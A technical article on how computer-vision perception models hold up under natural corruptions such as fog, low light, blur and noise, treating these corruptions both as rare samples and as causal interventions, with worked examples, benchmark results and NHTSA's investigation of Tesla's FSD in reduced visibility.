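# Robustness of perception models to natural corruptions: rare samples, causal interventions, measurement and improvement

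## What natural corruptions are and how an image comes about

Natural corruptions are changes to sensor data that come from the environment, the sensor or later processing and aren't designed to fool a model. Common examples are fog, low light, motion blur, sensor noise and heavy compression. Perception models are machine-learning systems that turn data from cameras or other sensors into labels, boxes or maps. They can be highly accurate on clear photographs but much less accurate when the same scenes are foggy or dark. Researchers want to know how large that loss is, which conditions cause it, how often those conditions occur, and what designers can do about it.

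### From the scene to the label

Suppose a car has a camera that reads road signs, and it is approaching a sign that shows a speed limit of 50. In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) use a similar example and sort corruptions by whether they enter the image through the environment, the sensor, or a later step they call rendering.

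An image begins in the environment, where light from the sun or the headlamps reflects off the sign and travels through the air to the camera. Fog scatters some of that light away and scatters other light into its path, so the black digits and the white background fade towards the same grey. This effect grows with distance. A low sun adds glare. Snow may cover half the sign, or a branch may hang in front of it (occlusion).

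Then the sensor turns light into numbers. A lens that is out of focus spreads each point of the sign over several pixels, and a poor lens bends straight edges. If the car moves while the sensor is collecting light, the digits smear. Photons also arrive at random, so every image has some noise. This noise is proportionally larger in dim light, which is why pictures taken in the dark look grainy. A pixel that should receive 100 photons will typically be off by about 10, or 10%, while one that should receive 10,000 will be off by about 100, or 1%.

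Rendering covers whatever happens to the raw reading before the model receives it. Quantisation rounds each brightness value to one of a fixed number of levels, commonly 256. JPEG compression divides the picture into small blocks and discards fine detail in each, which may include the stroke that distinguishes a 5 from a 6 on a distant sign. Drenkow and colleagues also include photo filters and conversion into line drawings under this heading. A model that processes images from a car camera won't encounter those, but one that sorts pictures from the web might.

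Finally, the model maps the finished image to a label, which is "50" if the prediction is correct. In the simplest case, the model receives the pixels but no record of the weather or camera settings that affected them.

### Loss, clean accuracy and severity

Engineers usually train and judge a model by its expected loss. A loss is a number that measures how bad one prediction is; the simplest version is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The expected loss is the average loss over all the images the system could receive, weighted by how often each kind occurs.

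Expected loss can hide failures in rare conditions. In an invented example, one image in a hundred shows dense fog. Model A errs on 2% of the clear images and 60% of the foggy ones, so its expected loss is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.0258. Model B errs on 1.3% of the clear images and 80% of the foggy ones, which gives 0.0209. B is better by this measure even though it makes more errors in fog. Drenkow and colleagues make the general point that a model can appear to perform very well without handling conditions that are rare but important.

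Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on images to which the testers have added no corruption. If the clear images in the example serve as the clean test set, clean accuracy is 98% for A and 98.7% for B, so B again scores higher even though it fails in fog. A clean test set made of ordinary photographs may well include a few that were already blurred or foggy.

Severity is a number for how strongly a corruption is applied, where zero means no corruption. It can be a physical quantity, such as fog density, or a step on an agreed scale. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of artificially corrupted photographs, has five steps for each type of corruption. Such steps rank the strength of one type of corruption, but step 3 of blur and step 3 of fog are not necessarily equally bad.

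### Causal graphs and structural equations

The stages of the imaging chain affect one another. At dusk, for example, a camera usually keeps its shutter open longer, so moving objects smear. A directed causal graph can represent such dependencies. Each variable is a point, an arrow runs from each direct cause (a "parent") to its effect, and no path of arrows leads back to where it started. A structural equation gives a variable's value as a function of its parents and an independent noise term.

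A toy camera shows how this works. Let L be the light reaching a pixel, in photons per millisecond. The camera aims for 1,000 photons but never exposes for more than 20 milliseconds. The car travels at 90 km/h, or 2.5 cm per millisecond. Three structural equations describe the exposure time t, the distance d that the car covers during the exposure, and the photon count N:

t = min(1000 / L, 20)

d = 2.5 × t

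N = L × t + √(L × t) × ε

Here ε is random noise with an average of zero and a typical size of one; the equations for t and d have no noise term. In daylight, with L = 1000, the exposure lasts 1 millisecond, the car moves 2.5 cm, and the noise is about 3% of the signal. At dusk, with L = 20, the exposure reaches its limit of 20 milliseconds, the car moves 50 cm, and the noise rises to 5%. The dimmer light increases both blur and noise, whereas blurring a daylight photograph with software adds only blur.

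Drenkow and colleagues draw a general graph of this kind, meant to fit many imaging problems:

| Variable | In the road-sign example | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Task (T) | Naming the sign | none |
| Appearance factors (part of E, the environment) | Fog, light | T |
| Distractors (also part of E) | A branch, a lorry | T, appearance factors |
| Concept (C) | The sign itself | T, appearance factors |
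| Sensor (S) | The raw reading | C, distractors |
| Renderer (R) | The compressed frame | S |
| Image (X) | The pixels the model receives | R |
| Label (Y) | "50" | T, X |

The task is at the top because it determines what counts as a nuisance. For a model that detects pedestrians, the speed sign is itself a distractor. Each row can also be expanded into a smaller graph, as the toy camera shows for the sensor.

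As the last row shows, the label in this graph depends on the task and the image, and the weather affects it only through the image. The model is meant to imitate the equation in that row. If the fog is so thick that no person could read the sign, the image no longer determines an answer, yet a test set that keeps the original photograph's label will still count any answer other than "50" as an error. Drenkow and colleagues therefore want definitions of robustness to state how a model should behave when the corruption falls between a tiny disturbance and an unrecognisable picture.

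A foggy photograph can be a rare sample from this chain as it ordinarily runs, or the result of an intervention in which someone sets the fog to a chosen value and lets the later steps run as usual.

### What the research had found by 2021

Drenkow and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University produced the graph as a by-product of reviewing the literature on robustness without an attacker. They found no suitable definition in that literature, so they built their own. Their review, revised in 2022, is now a historical document, but it still gives a useful picture of how the field measured robustness in its first decade.

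The reviewers followed PRISMA, a set of reporting guidelines for systematic reviews, and searched Compendex, a database of more than 27 million engineering records, for work from January 2012 to July 2021. One search combined terms for robustness, computer vision and deep learning. A second dropped the vision terms and covered only the leading conferences, since papers on general methods often don't mention vision in their abstracts. The reviewers then screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and kept 53 studies. They excluded work that dealt only with adversarial attacks, meaning changes that someone optimises to make a model fail. Such work made up nearly half of the exclusions, although they had not searched for it.

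Almost none of the 53 defined robustness mathematically. Most assumed that a model's performance should not degrade when its input does, but did not specify which conditions count, how severe they may be or whether their frequency matters. The terms remained unsettled afterwards. Gojić and colleagues (2023), in *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision*, define robustness as keeping performance under natural distribution shifts, whereas Drenkow and colleagues reserve "shift" for a real change in the conditions a system faces and treat corruptions as rare cases within the original conditions.

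The studies also focused mostly on image classification, where the model gives one label to a whole picture. Thirty-eight dealt with classification, four with object detection and two with segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel. A car has to locate a sign before it can classify it, so most of this evidence covers the easier part of the task. Twenty-five studies looked at corruptions from the sensor alone, nine at those from the environment and seven at those from rendering, while 13 robustness methods dealt with a mixture of all three.

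Thirty-one studies compared several categories of corruption. Noise did the most damage in 20 of them and blur in five. These results depend partly on how much of each corruption the experimenters chose to add, since noise is easy to add to a photograph at any strength and nobody had matched its severity to that of fog or compression. The counts therefore should not be read as a ranking of dangers on the road.

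The size of the losses is harder to dismiss. In 11 studies, a model still lost more than 20 points of accuracy to noise after the researchers applied their robustness method, and in six of those it lost more than 30. One method, which trained a network on deliberately difficult noise, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 11.2 points over ordinary training, but only to 50.4%, compared with 76.1% on clean images.

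Some of the published results probably also overstate how robust the models are. Eighteen studies put corrupted images into the training data, and in ten of these the test corruptions appeared to match the training ones, so the models were not tested on unfamiliar corruptions. The review excluded preprints without peer review, and its search ended in mid-2021, when convolutional networks still dominated the field. Its percentages therefore describe those networks and are of little use for judging the models of 2026.

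### Reduced visibility on the road

Systems that people use every day also encounter corruptions. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise constantly. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened the investigation, covers four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

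On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, six more incidents to examine, and an estimated 3.2 million vehicles in scope. The alleged defect is in the Tesla software that should detect when the cameras' view has degraded and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either missed the problem or raised no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis concluded that an updated version might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company also described gaps in its data and labelling, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

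The investigation was still open in October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it as being in engineering analysis. That stage has to come before a recall, according to the Reuters reporting in FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. NHTSA has not established that degraded images caused all nine crashes, and without a matching figure for miles driven in fog or glare, the crashes cannot give a failure rate.

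NHTSA sent Tesla its most recent detailed questions on 2 July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The agency asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and at what fog density or visibility range Tesla measured this. It describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common" in driving, but conditions that are common on the road can still be rare in a dataset. NHTSA also asks how many examples of these conditions are in the training, validation and test data for Tesla's software that detects a degraded view.

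## Corruptions as rare samples from the tail of a distribution

Drenkow and colleagues define a corrupted image by how seldom its conditions occur. It is a draw from the distribution that the system already faces, but one in which a variable of the environment, the sensor or the rendering step has taken an improbable value. For an environmental factor E, such as the weather, the condition is

p(E = e) < δ

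where e is a particular value, say dense fog, and δ is a small threshold that the analyst chooses. The values that meet this condition form the tail of the distribution. When such an image turns up, the roads, the camera and the climate are the same as they were the day before, and only the weather is unusual.

As the comparison of models A and B showed, performance in the tail barely affects average accuracy. If 1% of images show dense fog, and a model is right on 45% of those and 95% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 94.5%, only half a point lower than if fog did no harm. On a test set of 1,000 images, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.7 points, so a tester would have no reason to suspect a problem.

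Scarcity affects training too. A condition that occurs once in 10,000 images has a 90% chance of being absent from a training set of 1,000. Drenkow and colleagues emphasise the tail because developers can't directly optimise a model for conditions that its training data probably lack.

### Rare draws, shifts and values outside the support

Drenkow and colleagues use road signs to distinguish a rare draw from a distribution shift. Suppose a developer assumes that all images come from one region. Moving the cameras to another country shifts the distribution, because the signs, languages and landscape are different. Snow in Florida or Egypt is a rare draw, because the local climate already allows it with low probability. Testers who fill a Florida test set with snow make a soft intervention (they replace the distribution of one variable with one they choose), but they don't change the distribution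 of Florida's actual weather.

A value can also lie outside a distribution's support, the set of values with nonzero probability. In *RobustCLEVR*, Drenkow and Unberath (2023) treat this as an extreme case of distribution shift. If a developer's assumed distribution gives corrupted images zero probability, a test set of corrupted images is a distribution shift, even if the images look natural.

Whether a corruption counts as a rare sample therefore depends on the reference population, the set of situations to which the probabilities apply. A snow-covered sign is rare among Florida images taken over several decades but ordinary among images from northern Finland in January, and a model of Florida in July might give it zero probability. Pooling images from different places can also change the classification. If half of the images from a manufacturer's fleet come from Florida, where almost none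 show snow, and half from a place where 10% do, about 5% of all the images show snow. With δ at 1%, snow is in the tail of the Florida images but not of the whole fleet's.

Drenkow and Unberath warn against using the training set as the reference population, even though developers can inspect it. Their causal model represents beliefs about the true distribution, regardless of which images anyone has collected, so the absence of snow from a Florida training set does not put snow outside the support.

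It is also hard to justify assigning zero probability to any image from a real camera. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show that even the slightest Gaussian noise on the pixels gives every possible picture some probability density, and they advise scepticism about claims that two image collections have completely separate distributions. Calling an image "outside the support" usually reflects a modelling assumption more than a fact about the road.

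Most benchmarks do not establish how likely their corruptions are, and Drenkow and colleagues found that studies seldom examined this for synthetic corruptions in the setting of interest. The strongest fog in a benchmark might occur on one morning in a hundred, or it might be unlike anything a driver has seen.

### Why low density does not identify corrupted images

The condition p(E = e) < δ works for categories such as "snow", but not for continuous variables such as visibility and exposure time. Any exact value of a continuous variable has probability zero, so every value would be in the tail. Using probability density, which is probability per unit of the variable, fixes this but makes the result depend on the units. For example, a density of 0.0002 per metre of visibility is the same as 0.2 per kilometre, so with a threshold of 0.01, that visibility is in the tail when measured in metres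 but not when measured in kilometres.

Changing metres to kilometres at least preserves the ranking of values. Other changes don't. In an invented example, the visibility V is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 1,000 metres, so every value has the same density f(V). Another analyst prefers the extinction coefficient b, a measure of how quickly fog removes light from a beam, which is roughly 3 / V. The density of b is

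g(b) = f(V) × |dV/db| = f(V) × V² / 3

The factor V² / 3 is 400 times smaller at 50 metres than at 1,000, so the thickest fog now has a probability density 400 times lower than the thinnest, although both analysts are describing the same mornings.

Le Lan and Dinh prove a general version of this. Under mild conditions, an invertible transformation of the data can give each point almost any density, so the ranking can be reversed. For example, replacing each value of a single variable with its cumulative probability makes the density constant, so density can no longer identify rare values. Their argument already assumes a perfect density model, so better estimation can't solve the problem.

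Camera settings and processing affect pixel values, even though pixels are the standard representation of images. The large number of pixels causes a further difficulty. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to estimate the density of photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 grey pixels. From the average density, they estimate that about 10^5180 of the 10^9860 possible pictures are such photographs. A typical photograph then has a probability of around 10^-5180, so any threshold an engineer would choose puts all such photographs in the tail.

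Ranking photographs by probability density does not show which kinds are rare. Across 50,000 test images, the estimated densities differed by a factor of up to about 10^14000. Images from the low end still appeared in the sample because the probability of a group of images is density multiplied by volume, and low-density images fill a vastly larger volume. The low-density images were mostly crowded with fine texture, while the high-density ones showed small objects on blank backgrounds.

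Guth and colleagues also found that raising the contrast lowered the density and that brightness hardly affected it. Since fog reduces contrast, a foggy photograph might well have a higher density than a clear one, though they adjusted contrast directly and did not test fog. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports a direct test of blur on photographs of faces. Blurring always increased the density assigned by a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise, and stronger blur increased it more. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports a related failure, in which sketches and other pictures poorly represented in the training data still received high likelihoods.

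Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a different test, which checks whether the log density of new images is close to the average for the distribution. An unusually high value is therefore suspicious too. They illustrate this with a bell-shaped distribution centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but with d pixels, samples lie about √d standard deviations away from it and never look plain grey.

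The test caught several cases that a simple density threshold misses. But *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that nobody had yet applied the idea successfully to single images from general distributions, and a car's perception model has to assess each frame individually. Le Lan and Dinh show that typicality also changes with the representation.

### Using a percentile of a named variable

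A more workable definition of the tail is the set of images beyond a chosen percentile of one severity variable. If visibility is below 80 metres in 1% of images, those images are the fog tail. Selecting images with an extinction coefficient above 0.0375 per metre gives the same 1%, because the coefficient rises whenever visibility falls.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the variable and decide which end of it matters. An analyst who ranks images by fog, for example, will not find the ones with smeared digits. Le Lan and Dinh make a similar point about probability masses in general, which stay the same when the representation changes but depend on a deliberate division of the space.

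The analyst also needs the variable's value for each image in a representative sample, but photographs seldom come with a visibility measurement. Drenkow and colleagues suggest estimating such frequencies from metadata or from proxy measurements such as the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image degradation.

Any condition becomes rare if it is described narrowly enough. If fog occurs in 3% of images, it is outside a 1% tail, but "fog with a visibility between 80 and 90 metres" may be inside it. Using the whole range beyond a percentile prevents a common condition from counting as rare because of a narrow description.

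### Rarity, severity and combinations

A percentile measures how unusual a condition is, not how much damage it does. The foggiest 1% of images from a desert city may still be clear enough for anyone to read the signs. Exceptionally clear air also satisfies p(E = e) < δ, and it is harmless. The tail definition therefore includes harmless conditions and leaves out some natural corruptions that are both common and damaging, such as darkness, which comes every night and can ruin an image. A useful test report gives the frequency and severity of a condition as separate numbers.

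Two conditions can each be fairly common and still be rare together. Suppose 10% of a camera's images are dark and 5% have strong motion blur. If the two are independent, 0.5% of images have both, which is below a 1% threshold that neither condition falls below alone. But cameras tend to expose for longer in the dark, which increases blur. If 40% of the dark images are blurred, the combination makes up 4% of all images and is no longer in the tail. Blur is then much rarer in daylight, at about 1.1% of images, than in the dark. Drenkow and Unberath allow "rare" to refer to one variable alone (marginal rarity), a combination of variables (joint rarity) or one variable given another (conditional rarity).

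Joint rarity has to be limited to a few named factors, for the same reason that whole images can't be ranked by density. With twenty independent factors, each in the more ordinary half of its range, the combination has a probability of about one in a million.

### RobustCLEVR

In a simulated world, the experimenter sets the probabilities and so knows which samples are rare. Drenkow and Unberath built RobustCLEVR on this principle. Its scenes follow CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple solid objects. For each experiment on corrupted test images, they rendered 10,000 scenes with each of eight corruptions, for a total of 80,000 images. The corruptions were Gaussian blur, defocus, motion blur, clouds, glare, lens distortion, white noise and gamma (a non-linear change of brightness), although the results tables omit glare.

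Drenkow and Unberath tested six object-centric models, which learn to divide a picture into objects without labels. EfficientMORL (eMORL), GENESISv2 and IODINE work on pixels, while GNM, SPACE and SPAIR work through a series of glimpses. The hypothesis was that such models resist corruption because they rely on stable features of objects. The main score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), divides the area shared by the predicted and true object by the total area they cover, then averages the results. A perfect score is 100. They also measured how well each model reconstructed the clean picture.

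In three of the four experiments, the models were trained only on clean images, so the corruptions were outside the support of the training distribution. Drenkow and Unberath trained each method three times and reported the run with the best score on clean images, which they describe as an upper bound on performance.

#### Independent corruptions

The results counted against the hypothesis when each test image had a single corruption with uniformly distributed severity. SPAIR, the best method on clean images (73.0), scored 72.1 under noise, 57.9 under clouds, 47.0 under motion blur, 39.6 under lens distortion and 25.2 under gamma. The lens distortion score probably exaggerates the damage, because the scoring uses object outlines from the clean image. Lens distortion moves the objects, so even a model that traced them perfectly would lose points.

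Drenkow and Unberath then drew the severities from half-normal distributions, which mostly give values near zero but have a long tail of large ones. GNM's score fell from 43.1 to 27.1 on lens distortion and rose from 45.5 to 51.8 on gamma. They attribute the lower scores on lens distortion and motion blur to the long tail.

However, the average severity also changed. If the printed half-normal parameters are scales, average lens distortion became nearly five times as strong and average motion blur about three times as strong, while gamma and defocus became milder. GNM's score fell on all five corruptions that became harsher on average and rose on the two that became milder. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a long tail from that of a different mean.

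#### Chained corruptions

In the third experiment the severity of each corruption depended on the one before it. The order was clouds, blur, gamma, lens distortion, motion blur, defocus and noise, and the effects accumulated, so a "gamma" image had already passed through the cloud and blur steps. The ranking of GNM and SPAIR on gamma changed:

| Severity | Arrangement | GNM, mIoU on gamma | SPAIR, mIoU on gamma |
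|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | Independent | 51.8 | 30.9 |
| Half-normal | Chained | 55.5 | 58.7 |
| Uniform | Independent | 45.5 | 25.2 |
| Uniform | Chained | 53.3 | 46.8 |

With half-normal severity, GNM leads by 21 points when the corruptions are independent and trails by 3 when they are chained. With uniform severity, it leads in both cases, but by much less when the corruptions are chained. After all seven corruptions in the half-normal chain, the two methods both score 47.1.

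Drenkow and Unberath conclude that the structure of the causal model matters when comparing methods. The ranking does depend on the test distribution, but the dependence between corruptions may not be the reason. In the printed equations for the chain, gamma never exceeds 2 and averages about 1.3, where 1 means no change. In the independent version, gamma goes up to 3 with uniform severity and has no upper limit with half-normal severity. SPAIR does better than GNM on clean images and much worse under strong gamma, so milder gamma alone could have reversed the order. A fair test would keep the distribution of each corruption fixed and change only the dependence between corruptions.

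#### Rare corruptions in the training data

The fourth experiment comes closest to the tail definition. Drenkow and Unberath trained one model per method on 50,000 clean scenes and another on 50,000 scenes in which each corruption had a 1% chance of appearing, or about 500 images per corruption. For the second model, corrupted test images from the same process are rare draws, while a test set with uniform severities is a distribution shift. On this experiment's scale, where 1 is perfect, the half-normal test gave these mIoU scores:

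| Model | Clean images, clean training | Clean images, mixed training | Gamma, clean training | Gamma, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENESISv2 | 0.225 | 0.194 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| GNM | 0.550 | 0.543 | 0.493 | 0.367 |
| IODINE | 0.647 | 0.288 | 0.275 | 0.290 |
| SPACE | 0.123 | 0.732 | 0.123 | 0.617 |
| SPAIR | 0.716 | 0.708 | 0.290 | 0.624 |
| eMORL | 0.411 | 0.197 | 0.204 | 0.219 |

Drenkow and Unberath take these results to suggest that rare corruptions in training generally reduce robustness, except in SPACE. They note that this contradicts work on supervised models, where heavy augmentation (training on altered copies of images) helps. They suggest that corrupted images carry less information about the objects, or that including them leaves fewer clean images in the training set. They also suspect the training objective, since a model that learns by reconstructing its input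 may partly learn to reproduce the corruption. Having fewer clean images can hardly explain IODINE's collapse, because the mixed set was still about 92% clean and GNM and SPAIR lost almost no performance on clean images.

A failed training run is another possibility. After clean training, SPACE scored 0.123 in every column, whatever the corruption, so the model seems to have learned nothing useful. The same method reached 51 out of 100 on clean images in the earlier experiments, so a run can evidently fail without any corrupted data. IODINE's 0.288 may be a similar failure. eMORL, also after clean training, scored about 19 to 21 on clean images in the earlier experiments and 41 here. That gap is as large as the drop that Drenkow and Unberath link to the corrupted images, although the training sets were not identical.

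With one run per condition, nobody can separate the effect of the training data from random variation between training runs. The confidence intervals in the earlier experiments don't include this variation because they come from resampling test images. *ClevrTex* (2021), the benchmark that supplied the code for the six methods, reports results from three random seeds with their standard deviations for its main comparisons.

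Comparisons within a single model are somewhat safer. SPAIR's gamma score more than doubled while its clean score hardly moved, and the gamma score rose similarly, from 0.241 to 0.615, when severity was uniform. SPAIR probably learned something about gamma from roughly 500 examples. But GNM was trained on the same kind of data, and its gamma score fell by a quarter with its clean score intact. These runs show that a few rare examples in training don't reliably produce robustness, but not whether a developer should expect a gain or a loss on average.

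## Corruptions as interventions on the imaging process

Foggy images usually differ from clear ones in more than fog, for example in the time of day or the stretch of road. Comparing a model's accuracy on the two groups therefore doesn't show how much of the loss is due to the fog itself. An intervention avoids this problem by setting the fog directly, either in the real scene or in a simulation.

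### The image-formation graph as equations

Drenkow and colleagues make this idea precise by giving every variable in their causal graph an equation, apart from the task T:

Appearance factors: E_A = α(T, ε_A)

Distractors: E_D = β(T, E_A, ε_D)

Concept: C = γ(T, E_A, ε_C)

Sensor: S = ψ(C, E_D, ε_S)

Renderer: R = ρ(S, ε_R)

Image: X = λ(R, ε_X)

Label: Y = κ(T, X, ε_Y)

Each ε is a noise term. In the road-sign example, γ gives the sign's appearance in the current fog and light, and ψ combines that appearance with distractors, such as a lorry, to produce the raw sensor reading.

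This graph has no direct arrow from the weather to the sensor, so fog and light can affect the reading only by changing how the sign and the lorry look. This is a simplification, because a low sun also shines directly into the lens, and studying that glare requires adding the missing arrow.

Because each variable depends only on its parents and its own noise, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

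p(all variables) = ∏ p(V | parents of V)

A hard intervention, do(V = v), removes the factor for V and fixes V at v in the others. A soft intervention replaces the factor for V with a distribution p* that the tester chooses. Both leave the remaining factors otherwise unchanged.

For example, do(C = "50") puts a 50 sign in every scene. The task and the weather keep their distributions because they come before the sign in the graph. The distractors do too, since no arrow leads to them from the sign. The sensor reading and the pixels change, but the equations that produce them don't.

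### Exposure, aperture and ISO in dim light

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes three camera settings that brighten an image, each with a drawback. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. A wider aperture (the opening in the lens) also collects more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus. A higher ISO makes the sensor more sensitive but can add noise. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) notes that in poor light there may be no ideal compromise, so blur, shallow focus and noise can occur together.

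Suppose a car travelling at 90 km/h has a camera that uses an exposure of 2 milliseconds, an aperture of f/8 and ISO 100 in daylight. At dusk the light falls to 1/64 of its daytime level. The camera compensates with an exposure four times as long, an aperture that lets in four times as much light (f/4), and an ISO four times as high. The last column of the table shows what happens if an engineer fixes the exposure at 2 milliseconds.

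| | Daylight | Dusk | Dusk, do(exposure = 2 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 2 ms | 8 ms | 2 ms |
| Aperture | f/8 | f/4 | f/4 |
| ISO | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Distance the car moves during the exposure | 5 cm | 20 cm | 5 cm |
| Blur of objects out of focus, relative to daylight | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Noise as a share of the signal, relative to daylight | 1 | 2 | 4 |

At dusk, a single cause, the lack of light, makes all three distortions worse. Holding the exposure time at its daytime value removes the arrow from light to exposure time in the causal graph. The scene is just as dark, and the camera sets its ISO by the same rule, but that rule now gives a higher value because the shorter exposure lets less light reach the sensor. The motion blur returns to its daytime level and the noise doubles.

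Searching an archive for images with a 2-millisecond exposure would give a very different result. This camera uses short exposures in daylight, so most of the images found would be bright and clean. A short exposure is evidence about the light only if we did not set it ourselves.

Benchmarks that add blur to some photographs and noise to others implicitly use a causal graph without arrows between the corruptions. Drenkow and colleagues compared this arrangement with simulated domains in which five corruptions influenced one another. The effect of a corruption on its own was a poor guide to its effect in combination with others. A one-step increase in impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the picture, lowered the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 by 29.1 points when it was the only corruption, but by 12.4 and 7.0 points in two of the simulated domains. The other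 corruptions had probably already caused errors on many of those images, so there were fewer correct answers left to lose.

### Conditioning and intervening: fog at dawn

An invented example shows how much the two kinds of comparison can differ. A camera takes 20% of its images at dawn and the other 80% during the day.

| | Day | Dawn |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of fog | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy in clear air | 0.96 | 0.85 |
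| Accuracy in fog | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Conditioning on fog means selecting the images that happen to be foggy. Of all images, 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% are foggy dawn images and 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% are foggy day images, so 60% of the foggy images come from dawn. This gives

accuracy given fog = 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.62

Intervening means making every image foggy. Fog doesn't change the time of day, so dawn still makes up 20% of the images:

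accuracy under do(fog) = 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.74

The same calculations for clear air give 0.943 and 0.938. The naive estimate of the loss from fog is therefore 32 points, but the causal loss is about 20.

Time of day explains the whole 12.5-point gap. Dawn images are harder even in clear air and are more common among foggy images, which accounts for 4.9 points. Fog also does more harm at dawn (35 points) than by day (16 points), so averaging its effect over the hours when fog occurs adds the other 7.6 points.

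The useful figure depends on the decision. An operator who wants to know how often the system will be right on the foggy images it encounters needs 0.62. The 20-point loss is the effect of fog averaged over the camera's usual mix of hours. An engineer considering a device that removes fog perfectly needs another figure, because the device would act only on images that are foggy now. Accuracy on those images would rise by 27 points, from 0.62 to 0.894, and accuracy on all images would rise from 91.1% to 93.8%.

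The causal figures are correct only if nothing besides time of day affects both the fog and the model's accuracy.

### Moving probability into the tail

Corruptions can be treated as both rare samples and interventions. The tail definition identifies the rare conditions, and a soft intervention makes them common enough to test, like the snow in the Florida test set. In their review, Drenkow and colleagues recommend evaluating robustness this way, and also regard adding corrupted copies to training data as a soft intervention.

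But the measured accuracy depends on how the tester adds the rare images. Suppose half of the test images should be foggy. A soft intervention sets the probability of fog to 0.5 at every hour, which gives an accuracy of 83.9% in the example. If the tester instead fills half of the set with foggy photographs from the archive and the other half with clear ones, the accuracy is 78.1%. This second procedure also raises the share of dawn images from 20% to 38%, even though fog does not change the time of day.

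Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe the same mistake in a medical example. Doctors order a laboratory test depending on a patient's age and whether the patient is ill. If an analyst models a change in how often they order it but ignores age in the calculation, the new distribution may imply that the patients' ages have changed too. The analyst can still calculate a loss for such a shift, but it no longer describes a plausible change in how doctors order tests.

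Their own method changes one conditional distribution by a limited amount. In the fog example, it could multiply the odds of fog by four at all hours. The probability of fog would rise from 30% to 63% at dawn and from 5% to 17% by day, and overall accuracy would fall from 91.1% to 87.2%. Thams and colleagues prove that shifts of this type keep the support of the original distribution, so they don't make any previously impossible image possible. The tester can therefore reweight the existing images, for example by counting each foggy daytime image about 3.5 times. Reweighting becomes unreliable when a few images carry very large weights.

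They also limit the size of the shift because without a limit the worst case is absurd. In the medical example, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

### Combinations that never occur

Hard interventions can produce images outside the support of the original distribution. The toy camera from the first section always exposes for 1 millisecond in full daylight. Under do(t = 20), it exposes for 20 milliseconds in the same light, so the sensor collects 20,000 photons instead of 1,000. Software that blurs a daylight photograph without adding noise also creates a combination of blur and noise that the camera can't produce.

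Baek and colleagues carried out hard interventions with a real camera. They showed 2,000 photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with the ceiling lamps on or off. For the test images they used all 27 combinations of three ISO values, three shutter speeds and three apertures, as well as the camera's automatic exposure. The shutter ranged from 1/4 to 1/1000 of a second, the aperture from f/5 to f/16 and the ISO from 250 to 16,000. The combined effect of shutter, aperture and ISO on exposure differs by a factor of about 160,000 between the brightest and darkest settings. Some of the images had lost essential visual features.

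An automatic camera would avoid many of these settings, so average accuracy over the 27 combinations does not predict accuracy in use. The full grid is still useful for measuring the effect of each setting, because the settings vary independently of the light and of one another.

The studio also removed some of the usual effects of exposure and aperture. The pictures were still, so a long exposure caused no motion blur, and the screen was flat, so a wide aperture had no background to blur. The experiment therefore probably tested brightness and noise much more than motion blur or depth of field. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a later version, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, which used six lighting conditions and printed pictures, which were also flat.

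An unrealistic combination can matter for safety if a broken shutter or a software fault could cause it. Otherwise, a failure on it helps engineers understand the model but does not add to the expected number of errors on the road.

### Shifts as interventions and mechanisms as the stable part

Another causal account treats the change between training and operation as an intervention. On this account, a model is robust if it predicts well under every intervention in a given set. A model can achieve this by relying on mechanisms that stay the same. For instance, the way a lens focuses light does not change when fog becomes more common.

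*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) studies how to predict a number Y from inputs X when hidden variables may affect both. The aim is to minimise the largest expected squared error over a set of interventions. The paper proves that the causal function f, which describes how Y depends on X, achieves this if at least one intervention in the set makes X independent of the hidden variables. Setting X to a fixed value, written do(X = x), is one such intervention.

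If the interventions are only limited shifts, another function may do better. In a small invented model, H is a hidden variable and ε is noise. They are independent, each with mean zero and variance one, and s is a shift that someone adds to the input:

X = H + ε + s

Y = X + H

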